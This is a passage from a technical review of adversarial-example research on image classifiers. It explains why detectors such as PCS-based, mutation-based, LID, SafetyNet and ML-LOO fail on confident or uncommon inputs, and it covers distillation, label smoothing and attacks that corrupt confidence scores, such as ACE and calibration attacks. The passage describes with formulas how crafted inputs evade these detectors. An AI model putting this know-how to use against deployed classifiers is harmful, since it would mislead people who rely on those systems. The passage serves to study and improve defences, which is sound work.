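Zhang and colleagues say these two detectors collapsed because they depend on PCS and VRO. They did not test this explanation, but the counts of uncommon inputs in each cell make a test possible.

A simple detector that flags every input with low PCS and accepts the rest would be almost perfect on common inputs for the three smaller networks, where PCS had an AUC of at least 99.2%. On uncommon inputs, it would be right only about adversarial examples with both scores low and benign examples with both scores high, which are two of the six kinds. NIN has 22 of the former and 10 of the latter, so the detector would be right on 32 of 615 inputs, or 5.2%. Any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would give the same result,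 because none of KuK's inputs have a PCS in that range. The table compares the measured success rates with those of this detector and of a similar one that flags every input with high VRO.

| Network | Rule: flag low PCS | Rule: flag high VRO | Mutation-based detection | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 5.2% | 58.5% | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.8% | 63.2% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 30.1% | 34.6% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
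| MobileNet | 19.0% | 23.8% | 54.9% | – |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, mutation-based detection did almost exactly as well as the PCS rule. A success rate of 5.5% is much worse than guessing, which would give about 50%, and reversing the detector's answers would make them right 94.5% of the time. The detector was presumably still measuring distance to the boundary quite well, but KuK had selected inputs for which that distance gives the wrong answer. Much of the collapse on these networks therefore follows from how the inputs were chosen, and a detector whose only flaw was its reliance on PCS would have done just as badly.

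The comparison also casts doubt on part of the original explanation, Zhang and colleagues' claim that the label change rate is similar to VRO. The formulas are nearly identical, but if the two measures behaved alike, mutation-based detection should have scored near 58% on NIN. Instead it got about 34 inputs right, so it must have flagged at least 142 of the 176 benign examples that had low values for both scores, even though about nine in ten dropout runs agreed with the network on those examples.

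The likely reason is that dropout disturbs the network more than mutation does. Wang and colleagues' mutants are nearly as accurate as the original network, and their label change rates on attack outputs mostly stay near or below one half, as one would expect for images close to a slightly shifted decision boundary. Dropout runs disagreed on more than 80% of the attack outputs for ResNet-20. A small mutation seems to measure how close an input is to the boundary, while dropout also reflects whether a substantially altered network would still make the same mistake.

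The binary classifier is a less clear case. On LeNet-5, it got about 149 inputs right and the PCS rule would have got 148, which is consistent with a detector trained on logits. On NIN, it got about 157 right and the rule would have got 32, so the classifier had learned something besides the confidence gap.

On MobileNet, both rules predict a success rate below 25%, but mutation-based detection reached 54.9%. One possible reason is that the low-PCS inputs there were less extreme. The 83 benign examples with both scores low had an average PCS of 0.234, compared with 0.065 on NIN. With a thousand classes, a PCS of 0.23 can mean a probability of 0.25 for the first label and 0.02 for the second, and a slight mutation is unlikely to reverse that order. But even if the detector accepted all 83 and otherwise followed the PCS rule, its success rate would be only 40%, which leaves the rest of the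 difference unexplained.

The experiment does show that confident wrong answers are easy to find for these detectors, since KuK found them for most seeds on NIN without using gradients. A detector that relies on attackers stopping at the boundary has no protection against them. The percentages measure how many such inputs KuK happened to find relative to other kinds, which a user of the detector would not care about.

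### The mix of benign and adversarial inputs

The PCS rule scores 5.2% on NIN and 30.1% on LeNet-5, although it is right about the same two of the six kinds of input on both. The difference comes entirely from how many inputs of each kind the search produced. If all six kinds were equally common, the rule would score 33% on every network. The LeNet-5 column therefore should not be read as evidence that LeNet-5 is easier to defend.

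Success rates also depend on the proportion of benign inputs, which is 50% in every common set, but in the uncommon sets is 40% for NIN, 45% for ResNet-20, 77% for MobileNet and 87% for LeNet-5. By definition, an undefended network labels every benign example correctly and every adversarial example wrongly, so its success rate would be 50% on any common set and 87% on the uncommon set for LeNet-5. None of the three detectors reached 40% on that uncommon set, so all three did worse than no defence.

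On MobileNet, input transformation lost only 4.2 points and pixel deflection 9.4, but both did worse than no defence on the uncommon inputs. They scored 66.0% and 68.8%, while the undefended network would have scored 77%. On common inputs, they had improved on the undefended network by 20 and 28 points.

Most of the failures on LeNet-5 must have been false alarms. Its uncommon set has 426 benign digits and 65 adversarial ones, and the binary classifier got about 149 of these inputs right. Even if all 149 were benign, it wrongly flagged at least 277 benign digits, or 65% of them. The same calculation gives at least 62% for feature squeezing and 55% for mutation-based detection. Nothing gets past a defence when it wrongly flags a benign digit, so these failures don't fit Zhang and colleagues' statement that uncommon inputs "bypass" defences. False alarms can still cause problems, for example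 if a person has to check each flagged input.

False alarms of this sort also occur without a search program. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for adversarial inputs in particle physics, trained on simulated collisions. When the researchers ran it on real collision data from the CMS experiment, with no attack, it accepted only around 80% of the events at strict thresholds. The detector also flagged some clean simulated events as adversarial every time they retrained it, so chance in training did not cause those false alarms.

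For the two retraining defences, the uncommon set's mix of benign and adversarial digits had the opposite effect and made the fall in score look smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that distillation scored 90.8% and label smoothing 79.9% on the uncommon adversarial digits alone. Only 65 of the 491 uncommon digits were adversarial, which implies scores of about 97% and 96% on the benign ones. With an even mix, like that of the common set, distillation would score about 94% and label smoothing about 88%. Their scores would then have fallen by about 4.5 and 10.4 points, instead of the reported 2.2 and 4.7.

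### Retrained networks and transfer

Defensive distillation was the work of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It depends on a parameter called temperature, written $T$, in the formula that turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defender trains a network at high temperature on the ordinary labels and then runs every training picture through it. The resulting probabilities, such as 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", become the new labels. The defender trains a second network with the same architecture on these labels at the same temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 before using it.

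Returning the temperature to 1 in the last step makes the network much more confident. Suppose there are two classes and the network has learned to give one of them a probability of 0.9. This takes a gap of 2.2 between the logits at $T = 1$ and a gap of 44 at $T = 20$. When the temperature returns to 1, the gap of 44 leaves the second class with a probability of about $10^{-19}$, so the output hardly reacts to small changes in the picture. Papernot and colleagues found that the defence could shrink the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of $10^{30}$, and that it cut the success rate of their attack on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11%. The defence's inventors later acknowledged, in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), that newer attacks could evade it.

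Label smoothing changes the labels by a fixed formula, without a first network. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, write the new label as

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,q'$$

where $y$ puts all the probability on the true class and $q'$ spreads it over others. In the standard version, $q'$ is uniform over the wrong classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.9 and each wrong class gets 0.011. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on the gap between the true class's logit and the others, which discourages very confident predictions. In their experiments, smoothing generally improved accuracy under FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

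Distillation pushes a network's confidence up, while label smoothing pushes it down. A distilled network at $T = 1$ should be almost certain of nearly every answer, so few inputs will have a low PCS. Label smoothing trains the network towards a PCS of at most 0.889 in the example above. In both cases, the cells that KuK filled for the original network no longer describe the same inputs on the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues noticed this on LeNet-5, where most of the uncommon inputs became common after retraining.

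They also give transfer as the reason these two defences lost less than the detectors. KuK built its inputs for the original network, so an adversarial example has to carry over to the retrained network, which has different weights. Defence success still fell by 14 to 17 points on the CIFAR-10 networks, and they conclude from this that the uncommon inputs transfer better than common ones.

Carlini and Wagner independently support this, showing that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fool a distilled one. On NIN, 349 of the 371 uncommon adversarial examples had a PCS above 0.7, whereas examples from standard attacks averaged below 0.1.

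But the adversarial examples with high PCS fall into two groups, which suggest different results. On NIN, 165 had high PCS and low VRO. About three in four dropout runs repeated the wrong label for these, so another network might well make the same mistake. Another 184 had high PCS and high VRO. Nine in ten dropout runs disagreed with the wrong label for these, so they should transfer poorly. Distillation failed on about 131 of the 615 inputs on NIN, which is consistent with failures mostly in the first group. On ResNet-20, it failed on about 125 inputs, but the first group has only 93, so at least about 32 failures came from outside that group.

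Some of these may have little to do with transfer. KuK counts a noisy picture as benign only if the original network still labels it correctly, and discards the rest unless it is searching for an adversarial example. The retrained network has to label pictures that were selected using the original network and have noise of up to 0.3 per pixel value, so it probably makes some ordinary mistakes.

### Comparisons the study did not make

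Zhang and colleagues report only pooled success rates, apart from the two figures for adversarial digits on LeNet-5. Separate rates for each of the six kinds of input would show whether the retrained networks failed mainly on adversarial examples with low VRO, and whether mutation-based detection on MobileNet scored as it did because a large share of the inputs were benign.

A control with an equal amount of random noise would separate the effect of noise from that of confidence. It would also take little extra work, because many of the noisy copies with which KuK starts each search should still have ordinary confidence scores. Noise alone causes trouble for some methods. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that popular techniques for spotting inputs unlike the training data fail to flag even plain Gaussian noise.

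The study also doesn't test an adaptive attack. KuK uses the original network's scores and, like the attacks that produced the common inputs, doesn't account for the defence. The defence success rates on both sets could therefore be too high.

The binary classifier did much worse in an earlier test than in the 2020 study, where its success rates were 94.4% and 95.8%. Gong and colleagues had concluded that a second round of attack could not disguise adversarial pictures from their detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes an attack on the classifier and detector combined into one function, which fooled both every time. On handwritten digits, this required an average $L_2$ change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 when there was no detector. Even without an adaptive attack, the detector caught only 70% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a false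 alarm rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner trained and tested it against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the make-up of the common set may explain part of the difference.

The test's most important omission is adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues say in their review of earlier work that it resists a wide range of attacks, but none of the seven defences uses it. The average fall of 35% therefore can't be read as a result about defences in general, and the two detectors that fell furthest are a poor guide to a method that has no detector. Distillation and label smoothing are closer to adversarial training because they also change the network's weights, and they lost 10 and 13 points on average. But neither trains on adversarial pictures, so the similarity is limited.

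Zhang's poster abstract for the same conference, *Uncertainty-Guided Testing and Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning Systems* (2020), describes an investigation of whether KuK's inputs can make a network more robust, but it gives no figures. A fair test of a network retrained on these inputs would require running KuK on it again, because many of the old inputs would probably have ordinary scores after retraining, as they did on LeNet-5. A high success rate on them would be little evidence of how the new network handles inputs that are uncommon for it.

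## Detectors that read confidence and internal activations

In the 2020 test, the binary classifier and mutation-based detection did worst on uncommon inputs, probably because both responded to how close an input lies to the decision boundary. Other detectors use the activations in a network's hidden layers, which are the numbers its units pass forward before the last layer turns them into probabilities. Activations contain far more information than one confidence score, which could help these detectors when an attacker pushes a picture well past the boundary, but whether it does depends largely on the adversarial examples used to train them.

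### Learning from examples near the boundary

Most of these detectors are small classifiers. The designer attacks a thousand or more pictures, records some property of the activations for each original and altered picture, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. If the attack stops as soon as the label changes, every adversarial example in the training set lies next to the decision boundary. A rule that only detects closeness to the boundary will then appear to detect attacks.

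In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how well such rules carry over from one attack to another. One of their detectors used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's nearest neighbours are spaced. They trained it on outputs of the Carlini-Wagner attack against a CIFAR-10 network and tested it on five other attacks. The table compares it with a separate LID detector trained on each of those attacks.

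| Attack in the test | AUC, trained on the same attack | AUC, trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Boundary Attack | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| JSMA | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 76.3% |
| FGSM | 97.2% | 61.0% |

The first three attacks work in very different ways. The Boundary Attack, for example, uses only the network's labels and no gradients. But all three, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for a small change that is just enough to flip the label, and the detector detected them well. FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget, which can push an image far past the decision boundary. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 96% of DeepFool's outputs but only 17% of FGSM's. A detector trained on FGSM caught 82% of FGSM's outputs.

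FGSM and PGD also differ from the other three in limiting the $L_\infty$ distance, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner test keeps the attack the same and varies only how far past the boundary it goes. The Carlini-Wagner attack allows this, because it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2 + \alpha\,\max\Big\{F(x')_y - \max_{j\neq y}F(x')_j + \kappa,\; 0\Big\}$$

where $F$ gives the logits, $y$ is the original label and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term reaches zero only when the logit of some wrong label exceeds that of the right one by $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack is satisfied with a picture on the boundary. If only two labels are in contention, $\kappa = 2$ gives the wrong one a probability of 0.88 and a PCS of 0.76, already above the 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues counted as high. At $\kappa = 10$ the network is more than 99.99% sure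 of the wrong answer, and a detector that simply flags low confidence will miss the picture.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID describes the surroundings of a point rather than its distance from a boundary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, but realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways, so they occupy something like a thin, curved sheet in the space of all possible pictures. LID estimates the sheet's number of dimensions near a given point, using only distances to neighbours. In $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^m$, so when $m$ is larger, a larger share of the neighbours in any ball around a point lie close to the ball's edge.

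Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who proposed the use of LID on adversarial examples in 2018, estimated it with

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\ln r_k(x) - \ln r_i(x)\big]}$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour and $r_k(x)$ is the distance to the farthest of the $k$ neighbours. Suppose $k = 3$. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4, whereas neighbours at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 16. The hope is that an attack pushes a picture off the sheet, into a region where all its neighbours are roughly equally far away, and so raises its LID.

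The detector measures distances between activations, not pixels. It calculates one LID score for each layer, using 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 pictures, and a classifier combines the scores. The training set also includes pictures with random noise, so that the detector learns to tell noise from an attack.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied $\kappa$ for two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and EAD. EAD adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. It finds many pictures that fool the network and chooses the best by one of two rules. The "elastic-net" rule picks the one with the smallest mix of two distances, and the $L_1$ rule picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute changes. For each attack and each value of $\kappa$, they trained a separate detector on exactly that kind of example,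 which strongly favours the defender. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the detectors caught on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | κ = 0 | κ = 10 | κ = 20 | κ = 30 | κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.2% | 65.4% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 42.9% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| EAD, $L_1$ rule | 64.7% | 49.8% | 43.6% | 41.5% | 41.7% |

For Carlini-Wagner, detection falls by more than half between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 20$ and then levels off. EAD is less regular. Under the elastic-net rule, LID detected only 42.9% of the examples on the boundary, and detection rose at $\kappa = 10$ before falling again. The two EAD rows at $\kappa = 0$ differ by 22 points, though the only difference between them is which successful image the attack kept. The 89% therefore applies to one attack at one setting, and small changes to the procedure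 change it substantially.

The AUC understates this decline. For Carlini-Wagner it fell from 99.1% at $\kappa = 0$ to 82.9% at $\kappa = 40$, where the detector missed six examples in ten. Lu and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate for these detection rates. On MNIST, detection of Carlini-Wagner examples started lower, at 58.6%, fell to 31.5% at $\kappa = 30$ and rose to 48.9% at $\kappa = 40$.

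Earlier research had shown that high-confidence examples get past an LID detector trained at $\kappa = 0$. Lu and colleagues tried training on all confidence levels together, with five times as many adversarial examples, and the detector caught between 42% and 45% at every level on CIFAR-10. The mixed training didn't make high-confidence examples easier to detect, and it cut detection of Carlini-Wagner examples at $\kappa = 0$ from 89.2% to 44.6%. A likely reason is that the LID scores of boundary examples and confident ones differ from benign scores in different ways, so a simple rule can't fit both.

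They also attacked the network indirectly, using adversarial examples made on a different network. On MNIST, EAD examples with $\kappa = 40$ fooled the target network 98% of the time, and the LID detector caught about 31% of them. The examples transferred much less well on CIFAR-10, where only about 16% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 31% of EAD examples fooled the target network at $\kappa = 40$. Judging by the figures, the detector missed more than 60% of those that did.

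### Why high confidence can also make detection easier

A year earlier, *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) had reported the opposite pattern. Adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence tended to produce more abnormal activations, so the detector caught them more easily than DeepFool's outputs, which barely cross the decision boundary.

SafetyNet looks at units in the late layers of a network. It rounds each unit's output to one of two or four levels, which turns the whole layer into a code, and compares this code with codes stored from training. A code $c$ gets the score

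$$f(c) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|c-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

where the $c_i$ are stored codes, $y_i$ marks each as natural or adversarial, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. When $\sigma$ is small, only stored codes very close to $c$ count. The detector therefore works much like a search for a match among familiar patterns.

High confidence in a wrong label can make an attack easier to detect, because the attacker has to change the late activations a great deal to produce it, and this may create a pattern that no natural picture produces. As the attack goes further, the signal gets stronger for a detector that measures unfamiliarity and weaker for one that measures closeness to the boundary. LID doesn't directly measure either, and its response to a confident example depends on whether the picture has ended up in an empty region or among real pictures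 of the wrong class.

SafetyNet adds a second check for the examples that its detector handles badly. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the input if the ratio is too large. For example, 60% for "dog" and 15% for "cat" gives a ratio of 0.25, which is the limit for CIFAR-10. The limit for ImageNet is 0.5. It is hard for an attacker to pass both checks because a picture close to the decision boundary fails the confidence check, and one far from it tends to fail the activation check.

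When DeepFool examples were designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, 45.3% of those on ImageNet were misclassified and undetected with SafetyNet's activation check alone, and 2.3% with both checks. On CIFAR-10, adding the second check cut the figure from 22.0% to 8.3%. The second check also rejected 7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 11% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It would reject a much larger share of uncommon benign inputs. Zhang and colleagues generated benign examples for NIN with both scores low, and their average PCS was 0.065. With ten classes, a picture with so small a gap always has a ratio above 0.25.

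The detector's success against these attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because rounding the activations leaves the attacker with almost no gradient to follow. The designers smoothed the rounding step to give the attacker a usable gradient, but they acknowledge that the smoothed version can differ a lot from the real detector. An attacker with a closer approximation might do better.

The activation check can also flag unfamiliar inputs as adversarial. In one application, a network classified whether a photograph and its depth map showed a real scene, and two SafetyNet detectors monitored its activations. At least one detector flagged 12.7% of natural real scenes and 82.2% of pictures stored as low-quality JPEG files, a format that had not appeared in training. They flagged between 83% and 90% of adversarial pictures, about the same rate as for the JPEG files. The flagged JPEG files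 counted as successes because the system was meant to reject anything but an authentic capture, but for an ordinary photo classifier, most of them would be false alarms.

### Low, mixed and high confidence compared

Yang and colleagues designed ML-LOO for attacks of varying confidence. Its basic measure is the effect of leaving out one pixel value. If $f(x)_c$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ and $x_{(i)}$ is the picture with value $i$ set to zero, then

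$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

For a benign picture, most of these differences are small, because no single value matters much. For an adversarial example near the boundary, the differences are more spread out. ML-LOO measures this spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Checking a CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 additional runs of the network, one for each value.

This measure also fails when the network is confident, so Yang and colleagues apply it to individual units in the hidden layers as well. They reason that a high-confidence adversarial example drifts away from the original layer by layer, so the middle layers are still uncertain when the last layer is confident. A classifier then combines the spreads from different units.

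They compared four detectors on CIFAR-10. They trained LID, ML-LOO and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance on 1,000 Carlini-Wagner examples, with $\kappa$ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of its class. The fourth detector, from Feinman and colleagues, combines dropout uncertainty with an estimate of how densely training images surround the input. The table gives the AUC on new examples at $\kappa = 0$, at mixed values from the training range, and at $\kappa = 50$.

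| Detector | Low confidence | Mixed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 62.3% | 62.0% | 82.9% |
| LID | 44.5% | 64.9% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.1% | 64.0% | 96.6% |
| ML-LOO | 71.1% | 84.0% | 98.8% |

Every detector did best on high-confidence examples, as SafetyNet's designers would have predicted. LID scored 44.5% on boundary examples, worse than guessing, although it had reached 99.0% on them when trained only on boundary examples. So the measure alone doesn't determine which examples are easiest to detect. The 2018 study trained a new LID detector for each confidence level and found boundary examples easiest. Yang and colleagues trained one detector on examples that were all past the boundary and found boundary examples hardest. Their PGD results followed the same pattern as they varied the budget, with ML-LOO's AUC at 76.7% for a budget of 0.005 and 99.6%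 for 0.03.

ML-LOO was the best of the four in every column, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it caught only 42% of mixed examples and 21% of low-confidence ones, compared with 94% of high-confidence ones. An attacker can choose $\kappa$, so the 21% figure is the relevant one for a defender who trains this way. The attacks in this comparison were also not designed to evade the detector.

### Attacks that change confidence and keep the label

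An attacker can also change a network's confidence scores without changing any of its predicted labels. This causes harm when a person or program acts on those scores, such as a doctor who checks only low-confidence diagnoses or a lender that approves only the applicants with the highest-confidence predictions. Monitoring the network's accuracy would not detect the attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, call their version ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". It makes right answers look doubtful and wrong ones look sure. If $s(x)$ is the network's confidence in its predicted label, ACE takes one step:

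$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x)) & \text{if the predicted label is right} \\ x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x)) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the step changes the label, ACE halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it leaves the image unchanged. The attacker has to know the true label or have another model that can guess it well. An attacker without access to the network's gradients can use gradients from substitute networks and query the real one only for its labels.

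To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a user who accepts only the network's most confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. With a good confidence score, risk is low at low coverage and rises as the user accepts more doubtful answers. Averaging the risk over all levels of coverage gives one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve. A confidence score that ranked answers at random would give an average risk equal to the network's overall error rate, $e$. The worst possible score ranks every wrong answer above every right one, which gives an average risk of roughly $e(1 + \ln(1/e))$. In the table, the measured results for three ImageNet networks appear between these two reference points.

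| Network | No attack | ACE with substitutes, ε = 0.005 | ACE with full access, ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 62.5% | 28.2% | 63.8% |

With full access, ACE almost completely reversed the ranking. EfficientNetB0 still labelled 77.67% of the pictures correctly, as before, but almost all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were wrong. Without full access the attack was much weaker, except on ResNet50, where the substitutes were ten other ResNet50 networks.

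The changes were tiny, which makes the attack more impressive but limits how widely the results apply. One step in an ordinary image file is about 0.0039. After the halvings, the average change to EfficientNetB0's pictures was 0.0026, about two-thirds of a step, so rounding to whole steps would alter or erase it. The full-access results therefore apply to an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried a larger budget of 0.05 with substitutes. Changes of that size would survive in a file, and they raised EfficientNetB0's average risk to 30.1%.

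Dropout uncertainty was no safer. With full access and $\epsilon = 0.005$, an attack on MobileNetV2's ordinary confidence raised the average risk of a score based on 30 dropout runs from 9.5% to 62.3%. Attacking the dropout score directly raised it slightly less, to 58.8%. By contrast, on KuK's adversarial examples for the two CIFAR-10 networks, the normal network often gave a wrong answer with high confidence, but most dropout runs did not give that answer. KuK's random search and ACE's use of the gradient seem to produce different kinds of confident error.

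Ledda's 2023 study drops the requirement to know the true label. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \epsilon$$

where $U$ is any measure of uncertainty. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an overconfidence attack, which makes the network look sure of everything, including pictures it knows nothing about. Setting $\gamma = -1$ gives an underconfidence attack, which makes every answer look unreliable and could swamp the people who review doubtful cases. The study implemented only the overconfidence attack. The most effective version for classifiers pushed all the dropout runs towards whichever label the network already favoured.

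On CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, an attack aimed only at uncertainty reduced it faster than one that also had to change the label. The label-changing attack first raised uncertainty as the picture approached the decision boundary, and lowered it only once the picture was well inside the wrong class. An attacker who leaves the label alone can skip that initial rise, when a detector has its best chance of catching the attack.

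The study also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, to test whether uncertainty could pick out the unfamiliar ones. It could when the pictures were unaltered, but as the budget for altering the CIFAR-100 pictures grew, the networks began to reject familiar pictures before unfamiliar ones. The two studies had different results for ensembles, which are groups of networks that vote. In the 2023 study, ensembles were the least robust method, and the disagreement among their networks fell to around one millionth at a budget of 8/255. Galil and El-Yaniv had found that larger ensembles resisted ACE better. Both findings may hold, because the 2023 attack took 150 steps where ACE took one, and the studies measured different things.

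Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, implemented attacks that lower confidence and attacks that raise it. Their underconfidence attack minimises PCS, the gap between the probabilities of the predicted label and the runner-up, without changing the predicted label. When the original label was correct, the altered picture is still a benign example by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but has low PCS. KuK also searches for such inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack lowered average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5%, with accuracy unchanged at 88.1% and a median of about 43 queries per picture. The overconfidence attack raised average confidence to 99.6%.

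They then tested three detectors on these pictures, using PGD for attacks with access to the network's gradients and the Square Attack, which searches by trial and error, for attacks without it. One of the detectors, SpectralDefense, looks for unusual frequency patterns. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-100.

| Detector | Square Attack: changes label | Square Attack: lowers confidence | Square Attack: raises confidence | PGD: changes label | PGD: lowers confidence | PGD: raises confidence |
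|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 88.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 99.3% | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 100% | 74.9% | 94.2% |

All three detectors did worse on confidence attacks than on attacks that change the label. LID was little better than guessing when the Square Attack lowered confidence. SpectralDefense scored a near-random 52.3% against an attack that stops once confidence passes 99%. The median picture needed only one query, so many of the pictures the detector missed had probably hardly changed, which makes the low score less worrying. Results also varied with the data. On German traffic signs, LID still had an AUC of 88.8% when PGD lowered confidence, against 95.7% when PGD changed the label.

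### Uncertainty after adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to keep the label right, but it may not keep the confidence steady. Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, and concluded that AdvProp gave no significant protection. Their figures show some protection at a budget of 0.0005 with full access, where ACE raised the average risk to 14.5% on the AdvProp network and 29.2% on the standard one. At 0.005 the advantage was gone, with risks of 57.0% and 55.3%. Because AdvProp is meant to improve accuracy, it is a weak test of whether adversarial training protects confidence.

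Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined 23 networks from RobustBench trained to withstand attack. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. For each picture they calculated the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest uncertainty that an attacker can produce within the budget. A narrow span limits every attack on confidence that stays within that budget.

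Their theoretical argument covers two classes. Suppose the true probability of class A for some picture is $z$, and that an attacker can shift the network's probability by up to $\beta$ in either direction. Adversarial training then minimises

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

over the network's output $\alpha$, and the minimum is at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

Without an attacker, $\beta$ is 0 and the network outputs the true probability. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it outputs 0.82. Adversarial training therefore makes a network less confident than it should be, which leaves an overconfidence attack more room to raise its confidence. The defence against underconfidence attacks is more direct. With two classes, uncertainty is highest at the boundary, so a network that stops attackers from reaching the boundary also limits how uncertain they can make its output.

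The first half of this argument is less rigorous than the second. A lower starting confidence doesn't by itself stop an attacker from raising it a lot. The link between the boundary and maximum entropy also weakens when there are more than two classes. The proof also assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between attacker and defender.

The experiments used 150-step PGD to try to raise and lower the entropy of the networks' predictions on 8,000 pictures from each data set, within RobustBench's usual limits on perturbation size. Entropy can range from 0 to 2.30 with ten classes and from 0 to 6.91 with a thousand. The table shows a selection of networks.

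| Network | Robust accuracy | Average uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | 52.48% | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10: Peng 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10: Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10: Xu 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.89% | 0.920 |
| ImageNet: Liu 2023, ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 1.348 |
| ImageNet: Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | 29.22% | 2.272 |

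The average span on CIFAR-10 ran from 15% to 40% of the full range, excluding one network whose result Ledda and colleagues consider unreliable. Attackers could move the confidence of all these networks, but not from one extreme to the other. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks remained underconfident overall even after an overconfidence attack, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, four of the eight networks became overconfident.

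Robust accuracy only roughly predicted the span. The Xu network labels 64% of attacked pictures correctly, far more than the Addepalli network, but its span is nearly three times as wide. A narrow span also doesn't always mean that the confidence score is useful. Before any attack, the Addepalli network's accuracy exceeded its average confidence by about 39 points. It is hard to lower the confidence of a network that is already unsure about nearly everything, but that low confidence gives a user little information.

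The study did not run the same test on an undefended network, so its claim that adversarial training makes uncertainty scores more stable rests partly on a comparison with the 2023 results, where modest attack budgets were enough to make those scores useless. That comparison is reasonable, but it can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of other differences between the networks.

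Ledda and colleagues also measured how well entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures in six of the CIFAR-10 networks, using 8,000 ordinary test pictures and 800 pictures from CIFAR-100 classes outside the networks' ten. Without an attack, the AUC was between 81.6% and 84.0%. When PGD at 8/255 altered the unfamiliar pictures to make the networks more certain about them, the AUC of five networks fell to between 64.2% and 67.6%. The Xu network's AUC fell from 84.0% to 34.8%, so it was more certain about the unfamiliar picture than the familiar one in about two out of three comparisons.

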